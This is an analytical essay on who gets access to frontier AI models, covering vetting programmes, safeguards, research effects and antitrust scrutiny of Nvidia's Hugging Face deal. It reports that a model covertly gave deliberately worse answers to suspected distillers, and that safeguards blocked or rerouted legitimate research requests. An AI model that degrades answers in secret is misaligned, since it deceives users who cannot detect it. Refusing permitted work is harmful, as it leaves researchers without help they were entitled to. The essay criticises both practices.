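Anthropic decides who qualifies, and at the top level it reviews applications together with the US government. Individuals must show government ID, and testing firms need evidence such as professional accreditation. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work.

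Anthropic lets an approved company use the models on its own systems but requires separate permission to serve clients with them. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Such products could give dangerous abilities to people nobody has vetted. But Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, so the rule limits what some of its competitors can offer.

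OpenAI's best-known programme is for biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for qualified business customers in the United States. Early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. In September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI said it vetted organisations because of the risk of biological misuse, since a model that helps to design a treatment could also help to design a pathogen.

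OpenAI reviews the applications. In its preview form, *Request access*, it asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a named person accountable for safety, and controls against misuse by the organisation's own staff. A pharmaceutical company with a compliance department can meet these conditions much more easily than a three-person start-up can. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current levels of access. Discovery gives access to an older model under stricter monitoring, and Research includes the newer GPT-6 version. OpenAI allows neither in customer-facing products. University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate academic plan.

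Prices give a rough check on companies' motives for restricting access. Anthropic charges the same starting rates for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Rosalind as it did for the ordinary GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. Vetting and monitoring cost money, so the higher price doesn't prove that safety was a pretext. Still, Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI also requires trusted-access approval for a version of Astra set up for legal work, where a catastrophe is hard to imagine and confidentiality or a cautious product launch is a more likely reason.

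### The gap between staff and outsiders

Even vetted customers may have less access to models than a developer's own staff. In *Model access for third parties*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Nardo called this the model access gap and listed five causes, starting with the one likely to matter most. Developers may never release a model, or release it months late. They may add safeguards that make it less useful, or charge too much and set limits too low for heavy use. Outsiders may also lack ways to customise the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on their own examples).

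Developers have continued to release models widely beyond the Mythos level, which Nardo thought could plausibly be the last generation to get a wide release. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers still have stronger models that they haven't released, so delay does limit access, but so far it has mostly meant waiting months for a somewhat better model.

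The same delay would matter far more if AI greatly sped up research. Nardo illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model by AI Futures. In its forecast for June 2028, AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast for staff and about twice as fast for outsiders who get each model three months late. By February 2029, research is 84 times as fast for staff and 9 times as fast for outsiders. These figures are guesses, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders will often work on things other than software.

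Safeguards matter more now than Nardo expected, though mainly in a few fields. On a test of general scientific work, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so most scientists lose very little, but biologists can lose a lot. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to the weaker Opus models. R&D World reported the following month that the Mythos programme for life sciences was open only to invited American organisations. Researchers can now apply, but they still need Anthropic's approval.

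Safeguards also affect people who study AI. In the discussion below Nardo's post, one researcher reported that Fable blocked anything to do with a model's initial training, even on toy models. Another had worked on small models for about two million tokens without trouble. A third, who does strategy research, was blocked fairly often while only reviewing documents. These are anecdotes from the first weeks after launch, but they suggest users couldn't predict what would trigger a block. One participant pointed out that security researchers could apply to have safeguards relaxed, while AI researchers seemed to have no such programme.

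Cost is a minor obstacle for a job like the literature review but a serious one for research that needs a thousand copies of a model. Nardo is not very worried about cost and expects that philanthropists could pay for important safety work if developers charged no markup, but that wouldn't help a scientist in a field philanthropists ignore.

Nardo lists customisation last, because a model that developers have tuned well for their own staff should suit most outsiders too. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users can tune only old GPT-4.1 models. One reply to Nardo distinguished between using AI and studying it. Someone studying how training changes a model has to be able to train it and inspect its internals, however well it already answers questions. Open-weight models allow this, but the best of them are some months behind the strongest closed models.

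Anthropic made an exception in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The arrangement lets outsiders check the company's safety claims, but it doesn't extend access to the much larger number of people who want to use the models for their own research.

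### When a customer is also a competitor

Decisions about customers who might become rivals are the hardest to defend on safety grounds. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reported that when Fable 5 launched in June, it sent some suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with risky biology questions. AI researchers objected to the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Another policy damaged trust more than the rerouting did.

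That month, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* described how Anthropic could silently make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after many researchers complained. Konwinski objected mainly that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He wants a well-funded research commons as an alternative to such companies.

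Secrecy makes some sense as a defence against copying, since a distiller who sees a refusal can rephrase the question. But for an honest researcher, it is much worse than a refusal. If a model gives deliberately poor advice on an experiment, the researcher may conclude that the idea failed and never find out why. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had already met refusals, stopped using Fable for research on model designs for fear that even the answers it gave might be deliberately poor. The policy also relied on guessing users' purposes, and a student training a small model can look a lot like a competitor. Anthropic could have protected its models by refusing openly, so safety is a weak justification for hiding what it did.

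Anthropic has also cut competitors off openly. EA Crux Project's *Structured access* lists two cases from 2025, and established news outlets covered both at the time. In one, in June, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a coding tool company. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, though it never did. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

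In August Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access. Wired reported that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarks and safety tests, so safety seems unlikely to have been the reason for the ban. In both this case and Windsurf's, Anthropic's stated reasons were about competition, contract terms and capacity. OpenAI could use its own models instead, but Windsurf had built a product around other companies' models and had to find replacements within days.

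### Will access stay scarce?

In *Cut Off* (May 2026), Leicht argued that access to the strongest models would become scarce and selective for three reasons that reinforce one another. Developers would restrict models that could help attackers or be copied. They would also run short of compute, because each extra customer uses up chips. The US government, once it oversaw releases, would use access to further its own interests.

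Leicht expects cheaper computing to help little. He argues that efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap, but each new frontier model costs more than the one before, and a company competing with others needs the best. Prices have since fallen, however. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 and $125 per million tokens in April and charged $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5.2 now starts at $8 and $40, a fall of 68% in about eight months, while the models improved.

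This is decent evidence against the compute argument, but the first price applied to a small group of partners and may never have been a market price. A newer model may also use more tokens on the same task, so the bill may fall by less than the rate. The large premiums for fast service suggest that compute is still scarce. But Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their flagship rates by a fifth, to the same figures, as one would expect if they were competing for the same customers.

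On security, Leicht was right about the pattern but has so far been too pessimistic about how long it lasts. Access to Mythos models began with about fifty organisations, reached more than 200 within two months, and by October was open to applications from individual researchers. Government involvement has been less predictable. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic later restored both models.

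Copying raises both commercial and security concerns. An article in Just Security argues that distillation by Chinese laboratories undermines the revenue that pays for American research and could pass frontier abilities to China's armed forces. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes some disagreement about how much distillation helps, because a stronger model's answers don't always improve a weaker one and large-scale copying still takes plenty of compute.

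The most obvious reply to Leicht is that customers who lose access can download an open-weight model. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Access to frontier AI will soon be limited*, complained that the essay never mentioned these models, even though they were months rather than years behind the frontier. This reply is weaker if open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, because successful restrictions would then leave their models further behind. If they don't, customers have a more secure alternative, and the leading companies have less reason to restrict access for fear of being copied.

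Open-weight models also limit what a developer can charge for routine work. A European start-up that loses access to Claude could still run most of its business on an open-weight model. A bank that had to rely on one to defend itself against attackers with a newer model would be worse off.

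## What does concentrated control do to scientific research?

Most scientists who use frontier models want a tool to help with a proof, a dataset or a molecule, and they care how good the model is and what it costs. A smaller group studies the models themselves, and often learns more from a weak model whose internals it can inspect than from a strong closed one.

### Results from unreleased models

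In October 2026 a Claude model that Anthropic had not released overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that any method would still need exponential time on the hardest cases, at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n.

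Anthropic says the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. That output would cost $560 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens. This excludes input tokens and any failed attempts, but many university departments could have paid that much if the model had been for sale.

Science lost little in this case. Within eleven days, Anthropic published the algorithm under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, along with a proof that a computer can check. An internal model at OpenAI proved a similar result at about the same time. Outsiders could examine both results without using either model. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* works out from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The result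 therefore has no practical use yet, but it removes the support for many proofs that other problems are hard.

Companies alone decide which problems their unreleased models work on. In August an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, Anthropic says, the model spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis, which an AI-assisted proof settled in November. Number theorists with better ideas about where to look had no access to such a model. Outsiders also don't know how many other problems these models tried and failed to solve, so it is hard for them to judge how good the models are at research.

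### The disputed enzyme discovery

A mathematician can check a proof without the model that found it, but a discovery in biology takes more work to confirm. In September, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

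One report described a family of these enzymes in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, in units of about 200 letters. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

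Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found the pattern first. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which summarises his New York Times interview, the team had studied the enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than one. The team had published none of this, but had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used the material to train later models.

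He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and he said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts that he later called it "essentially the same finding" in an interview with CNN. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its molecular biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

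The Copenhagen team may have noticed the repeats first, and Claude may still have found them independently, since anyone who looks closely at the DNA can see them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Yoon and colleagues also have records of the agents' sessions, in which Claude picks out the repeats by reading the sequence. Independent discovery seems the most likely explanation, but the session records can't show what the model had learned beforehand. Only Anthropic can inspect the training data, so outsiders have to rely on its account of what the data contain.

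How much credit Claude deserves is a separate matter. Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report, which says the search ran "without human intervention" but that afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. That seems fair, although sorting 200,000 enzymes in a day is still useful.

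The dispute exposes a conflict of interest that would exist even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. Anthropic sells Claude to biologists and has run its own biology laboratory since the spring of 2026, so a university team that puts unpublished work into Claude is giving it to a possible rival. Mestre responded by giving up Claude, which protects his work but leaves him without a good tool. His team also couldn't easily have run the same search. The agents used about 210 million tokens, which would have cost at most $10,500 at Mythos 5's output price, but Anthropic's Mythos programme was still closed to European biologists.

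### Computing power at universities

Universities once trained many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Of those in the top quarter for computing power at the time, academic laboratories made about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters, industrial laboratories alone made 16 and universities alone made one. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'.

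These figures are out of date, and the gap has probably widened since. Leading developers were increasing their compute about fourfold a year, and few university budgets can have grown that fast.

In a recent experiment at Anthropic, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that a single 48-hour experiment used up to 12,500 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. That is about 260 chips running at once. A university group with one server of eight such chips would need about 65 days for the same amount of computing.

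The group could rent more chips, so a well-funded laboratory could run the experiment, but few could afford to repeat it every week. Faster design also shortens only part of the work. Two outside companies made and tested Claude's proteins, which still takes weeks whoever designs them.

### Studying the models themselves

An AI researcher may want to know why a model gave an answer, whether it had seen the question before, or when in training it acquired a skill. The developer's choice of what to release determines which of these the researcher can find out.

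| Task | API access | Open weights | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how often answers are biased | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the test on the same model years later | Only if the developer still offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Examine or alter the model's internal workings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training text for the source of an error | No | No | Yes |
| Compare the model at different stages of training | No | Rarely | Yes |

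Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory, publishes the training data, code and checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its Olmo models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes several studies that used these releases. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities showed that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. A search for a question's exact wording would miss a paraphrase, so the researchers needed the training text itself. The leading companies don't publish their training data, and their benchmark scores may have the same flaw. That would matter for Hassabis's plan to use benchmarks to decide which models to regulate.

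Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo to study demographic bias in medical applications. They also tested whether the stated end date of a model's knowledge matches the information it relies on. Another team, including scientists at MD Anderson Cancer Center, searched Olmo's training text to investigate how models reason about drug names.

Ai2 says a fully open model was essential in all these cases. That is convincing for the benchmark study but probably too strong for the work on bias, since researchers can measure bias through an API, though they can't trace it to the training data. Olmo's models are also much weaker than frontier models, which Ai2 can't fix by being more open. Findings about Olmo may therefore not hold for the models that hospitals and companies use.

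Anthropic's staff can examine the internals of a frontier model. Yoon and colleagues traced Claude's recognition of the repeated DNA to particular signals within Mythos 5, and almost nobody outside the company could repeat that analysis.

Safeguards also hinder some experiments. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the model handled 95% of cases without passing them to the weaker Opus 4.8, pharmaphorum reported. That average can hide much higher rates of rerouting in some fields. If a tenth of all requests came from biologists and security researchers, and all the rerouted requests were theirs, half of their requests would go to the weaker model. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the policy: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

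Rerouting can also spoil the data for researchers studying Fable itself, because some of the answers come from a different model. Anthropic now shows an alert when this happens, so researchers can at least discard the affected answers.

### OpenAI's free accounts for academics

OpenAI has responded to complaints about unequal access by offering free accounts. In July 2026, it promised in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* to give 100,000 researchers its frontier models through 2027. Applicants had to work at a university with high research activity. Each could invite four collaborators, who counted towards the 100,000, so 20,000 full teams would fill every place. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that each place was roughly equivalent to a year of the $200-a-month Pro plan.

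Demand soon exceeded the places available. By August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 places, according to a University of Oklahoma letter to staff, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). OpenAI would choose the first 10,000 by lottery.

For the next round, in November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives new winners three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to 12 months. Plus has long cost about $20 a month, so at list prices, the most a team could receive over a year has fallen from $12,000 (five seats at $200 a month) to about $720.

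Applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. The fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics, so social scientists don't qualify. Under the August rules, students could join only by invitation.

OpenAI let earlier winners keep their original terms, but it can decline to renew free places, and all of a team's places expire together. If OpenAI doesn't renew them, a laboratory that has built its methods around ChatGPT will have to pay or change those methods. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the programme could help OpenAI earn more from universities, to which it has offered a separate ChatGPT plan since 2024. OpenAI doesn't train on participants' data by default, but it may study how they use ChatGPT and combine those records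 with public data.

The programme offers much less to people who study AI. Many of them ask for model weights and training data, as Axios noted, but the programme includes neither. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding the weights helps prevent misuse. OpenAI separately provides up to $1,000 of API credits for research on AI's risks and social effects, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. That buys 25 million output tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, more than Claude needed for 3-SAT. However, the credits work only on publicly available models.

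Safety researchers must also follow OpenAI's usage policies. If OpenAI suspends their access by mistake, they can appeal only to OpenAI. A researcher who tests whether a model will give dangerous answers therefore depends on the goodwill of the company that made it.

### The case for letting commerce pay

Businesses and subscribers cover most of the cost of developing a frontier model, and a biologist can then use it for a small fraction of that cost. Public funding for a model would have to compete with funding for hospitals and schools. Commercial developers also have a strong reason to keep improving their models, and mathematicians benefit even when the improvements weren't made for them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5.5.

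Because AI companies sell access to anyone, scientists also don't need a committee's approval to use their models. Astronomers apply for time on a large telescope and may wait months, while anyone with a subscription can try an idea the same day. OpenAI says about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics and send about 8.4 million messages. Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, for example, used GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems, then checked and refined it themselves.

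Companies also pay for science that has no obvious market, such as the 3-SAT algorithm. Anthropic has announced a programme to find drugs for neglected diseases, though R&D World reported that the programme was partly a way to gain credibility with the drug companies that buy Anthropic's software. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million to outside research through 2027, including the free accounts.

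OpenAI's figure of 1.3 million is its own count and depends on what it classes as advanced science. Still, other evidence suggests that many scientists have more access than they use. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own. For most of those who hadn't adopted agents, lack of time or training may be a bigger obstacle than any company's restrictions.

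This is a strong case for selling AI to scientists but a weaker one for keeping researchers from studying how the models work. Some secrecy protects revenue, because a developer that published its weights would lose customers to cheaper hosts. But a developer would lose few sales by letting a few hundred vetted researchers examine a model on the company's own computers, and Anthropic already gives six METR employees similar access.

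### How to tell whether companies steer research

A company steers research if scientists choose different questions because of what it offers or withholds. Every new instrument influences which questions scientists choose to some extent, often for the better. This influence becomes a problem when scientists drop important questions because a company won't support the work, or avoid findings that might lead the company to cut off their access.

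The evidence is suggestive but weak. Google released BERT, an early language model, for anyone to download in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT and its close relatives in 2019 and 65 in 2021, nearly 3% of the conference's papers. Researchers evidently work on what they can get, but BERT was also very good, and many may have chosen it for that reason. The same study found that purely academic teams lost more ground in topics where papers increasingly mentioned computing power. That could be because cost drove them out or because industry hired the people who worked on those topics.

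OpenAI's lottery could provide much better evidence. If all the teams were full and eligible, about 2,000 won places and 11,000 lost. Because chance separated them, the two groups should have been alike at the start, and free access would be the likely cause of any large difference in what they studied later. Suppose 10% of the losing teams go on to publish on a particular topic. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

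√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/2,000 + 1/11,000)) ≈ 0.0073

A shift of about 1.5 percentage points, roughly twice that, would therefore be hard to explain by chance. The measured effect would be smaller than the true one if many losing teams bought their own accounts or won places later.

If the winners moved from fieldwork to computation, that would show influence but not necessarily harm. It would be more worrying if they published fewer critical studies of OpenAI's products or stopped working on open models. To compare the winners with the losers, independent researchers would need both lists from OpenAI.

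They could study safeguards in a similar way, by comparing biology topics that Fable's filters often block with closely related topics that they don't, before and after June 2026. Papers take a year or more to appear, so new project proposals would show a change sooner. If neither comparison showed a difference, the fear that companies are steering science would look overstated.

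## What can antitrust law do about it?

Governments can use antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, against AI companies without waiting for new legislation. Antitrust law applies to agreements between companies, the conduct of a single powerful company, and mergers.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Companies may not agree to restrain trade unreasonably (Sherman Act, section 1) | Companies may not agree to restrict competition, unless customers share in benefits that outweigh the harm (Article 101) |
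| One powerful company | A company may not gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals (Sherman Act, section 2) | A dominant company may not abuse its position (Article 102) |
| Mergers | Illegal if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially (Clayton Act, section 7) | The Commission must stop those that would significantly impede effective competition (Merger Regulation) |

Rivals that fix prices or divide up customers break the law whatever their size, but charging the same price without an agreement is legal. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, charge identical rates for their flagship models. To bring a case, officials would need evidence of an agreement, such as messages between executives, because companies that watch each other's prices often end up charging the same.

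An agreement between companies to slow AI development could also restrain trade, even if their motive was safety. In September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Why size alone is lawful

In a monopolisation case, a US court asks whether the company has monopoly power, and whether it got or kept that power by excluding rivals instead of selling something better. Judges usually look for a market share of around two-thirds or more and rarely find a monopoly below half. European officials can act sooner because they presume that a company with half the market is dominant. They can also punish a dominant company for unfairly high prices, which US law doesn't forbid.

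A developer that gets ahead by training a better model, and then charges a lot for it, has not broken US antitrust law. The usual justification is that companies would try less hard if success were illegal. But this leaves several complaints about frontier developers outside the law's reach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within months of one another, so it would be hard to show that any of them has a monopoly in general-purpose models. Unreleased models have no market for officials to examine. US companies can also generally choose their customers, so it would have been difficult for Windsurf to sue when Anthropic cut off most of its access to Claude. And US courts protect lobbying, even by companies that hope to hurt their competitors.

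Officials have stronger grounds to act elsewhere in the supply chain, where some market shares are close to 90%, and when one company buys another. They can challenge a deal before it harms competition, because they only have to show that harm is likely.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them. The site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, used by over 18 million people and 200,000 companies, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping its staff, according to the Taiwanese report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

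To assess a purchase of Hugging Face by Nvidia, officials would need a theory of harm, an explanation of how the deal could weaken competition even though the two companies don't sell the same thing. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, wouldn't help because Hugging Face doesn't make chips, so buying it wouldn't change Nvidia's share of the chip market.

The main theory is that Nvidia could steer developers towards its own chips. Someone who downloads a model usually runs it on Nvidia's processors (Fortune, 2026). Google, Amazon and others are designing their own chips to reduce dependence on Nvidia. If Hugging Face's software worked best on Nvidia hardware, or supported a competitor's new chip six months late, a developer might never try the alternative. Nvidia would also see which models and datasets were becoming popular, as Axios noted, and could design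 its next products around them before its rivals knew.

Whether Nvidia would do this depends partly on the cost. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year. Suppose favouritism drove away a third of its paying customers, losing it $50 million a year, and Nvidia makes $20,000 on each chip (an invented figure). Selling 2,500 more chips a year would make up the loss, and a single large data centre holds far more than that. Nvidia is also paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which suggests that it wants more than the company's present business.

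Nvidia's ability to steer developers is more doubtful. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to another website, and the biggest chip buyers have engineers who test hardware themselves. Small companies and university groups are more at risk of being steered, because they tend to use whatever works the first time.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that developers won't have to use Nvidia's technology. Nvidia also says the site will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. It has a commercial reason to keep these promises, because developers who stopped trusting the site could leave. Promises in a press release are difficult to enforce, but officials could penalise Nvidia for breaking them if they were conditions of approval. Officials would still have trouble detecting subtle favouritism,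 such as assigning fewer engineers to a rival's chips.

The US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). At the end of October, the department had not publicly announced a lawsuit or a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The department doesn't sound eager to sue the leading American chipmaker, though it kept open a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden.

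That investigation covers Nvidia's other deals and how it sells chips. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters story by 鲍. This practice, called tying, can be illegal for a company with as much market power as Nvidia. France's competition authority is also investigating Nvidia and had almost finished in July, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

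### Why the deal falls below Europe's thresholds

In the United States, companies generally have to notify officials of a deal worth more than about $130 million, so the Hugging Face purchase easily qualifies. The European Union looks at the companies' sales instead. Under its main test, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in EU sales. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) points out that Hugging Face would not normally qualify. Its worldwide sales are $150 million, or roughly €130 million, so it would fall short even if all its customers were European. A second test lowers the figure to €100 million but also requires substantial sales in at least three member states. To reach €100 million, Hugging Face would have to make about three-quarters of its sales in the EU.

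Turnover is a poor test for a young technology company that gives most of its service away, though it is sensible for cement makers, whose importance roughly matches their sales. Nvidia is paying nearly $13 billion for a business whose turnover makes it look insignificant.

In 2024, European officials found a way to review Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose negligible revenue put the deal below the normal merger thresholds. Run:ai's software helps companies share out work among large numbers of chips. Italian law lets the national authority "call in" a deal below the thresholds if it may endanger competition. The authority called in the Run:ai deal, then referred it to the European Commission under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation.

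The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions five weeks after Nvidia notified it of the deal. In a press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said Nvidia was probably dominant in graphics processors for data centres. It had examined whether Nvidia could make its chips work badly with competing software, or Run:ai's software work badly with competing chips. It concluded that widely used tools would keep Nvidia's chips compatible with competing software, and that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai. ARTICLE 19 criticised the decision in its piece *European Commission*. The group had asked for an in-depth investigation because it thought the deal would strengthen Nvidia's hold on the chip market.

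Although Nvidia had got what it wanted, it asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to take the case. In *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in powers are "loosely defined" and discretionary, and that companies can't predict who will review a deal if referrals are based on them. It also argues that Italy requested the referral too late.

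Nvidia relies on a September 2024 judgment about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests. The EU's highest court ruled that the Commission can't accept a referral from a national authority that has no power to review the deal itself. As the law firm Weil explains, the court did not decide whether a discretionary call-in power is enough. At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without legislation (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why the company hadn't challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*).

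The court is due to rule on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can appeal. Nvidia would keep Run:ai whatever the outcome, but the judgment will affect who can examine the Hugging Face deal. In June, nine EU countries had call-in powers and another twelve were due to get them. If the Commission wins, any of the nine could call in the purchase and pass it to Brussels, while if Nvidia wins, they could still review it separately. Geoffrey Gray, an Irish competition official, said separate reviews would create "a huge headache", with different authorities examining the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Gray also said nearly all of these countries, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger each, so companies may be overstating the burden.

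The Commission would still have options after a defeat. Germany and Austria can review some deals based on price, and a referral from either wouldn't depend on a call-in. Authorities can also challenge a completed merger as an abuse of dominance, as the EU's highest court confirmed in Towercast (2023). The Commission has already said that Nvidia is probably dominant, which would help such a challenge. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal, arguing that Europe could escape dependence on American models only to become dependent on Nvidia's chips.

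If the Commission gets the case, a recent judgment may help it. Booking, which has 60 to 70% of online hotel bookings through travel agencies in Europe, wanted to buy eTraveli, which sells flights. The Commission blocked the deal because flight customers might also book hotels, and the General Court agreed on 9 September 2026. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, quotes the judges as accepting that a gain in share of "a few tenths of a per cent" can be enough if it helps keep a weak market as it is. On the American concentration index, a company with a 65% share that gained 0.3 percentage points from a rival would add 2 × 65 × 0.3 = 39 points, well below the 100 that trigger the presumption of harm. Nvidia's position in chips is even stronger than Booking's in hotels. But Schrepel considers the ruling narrow, and Booking can still appeal.

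### Deals that avoid merger review

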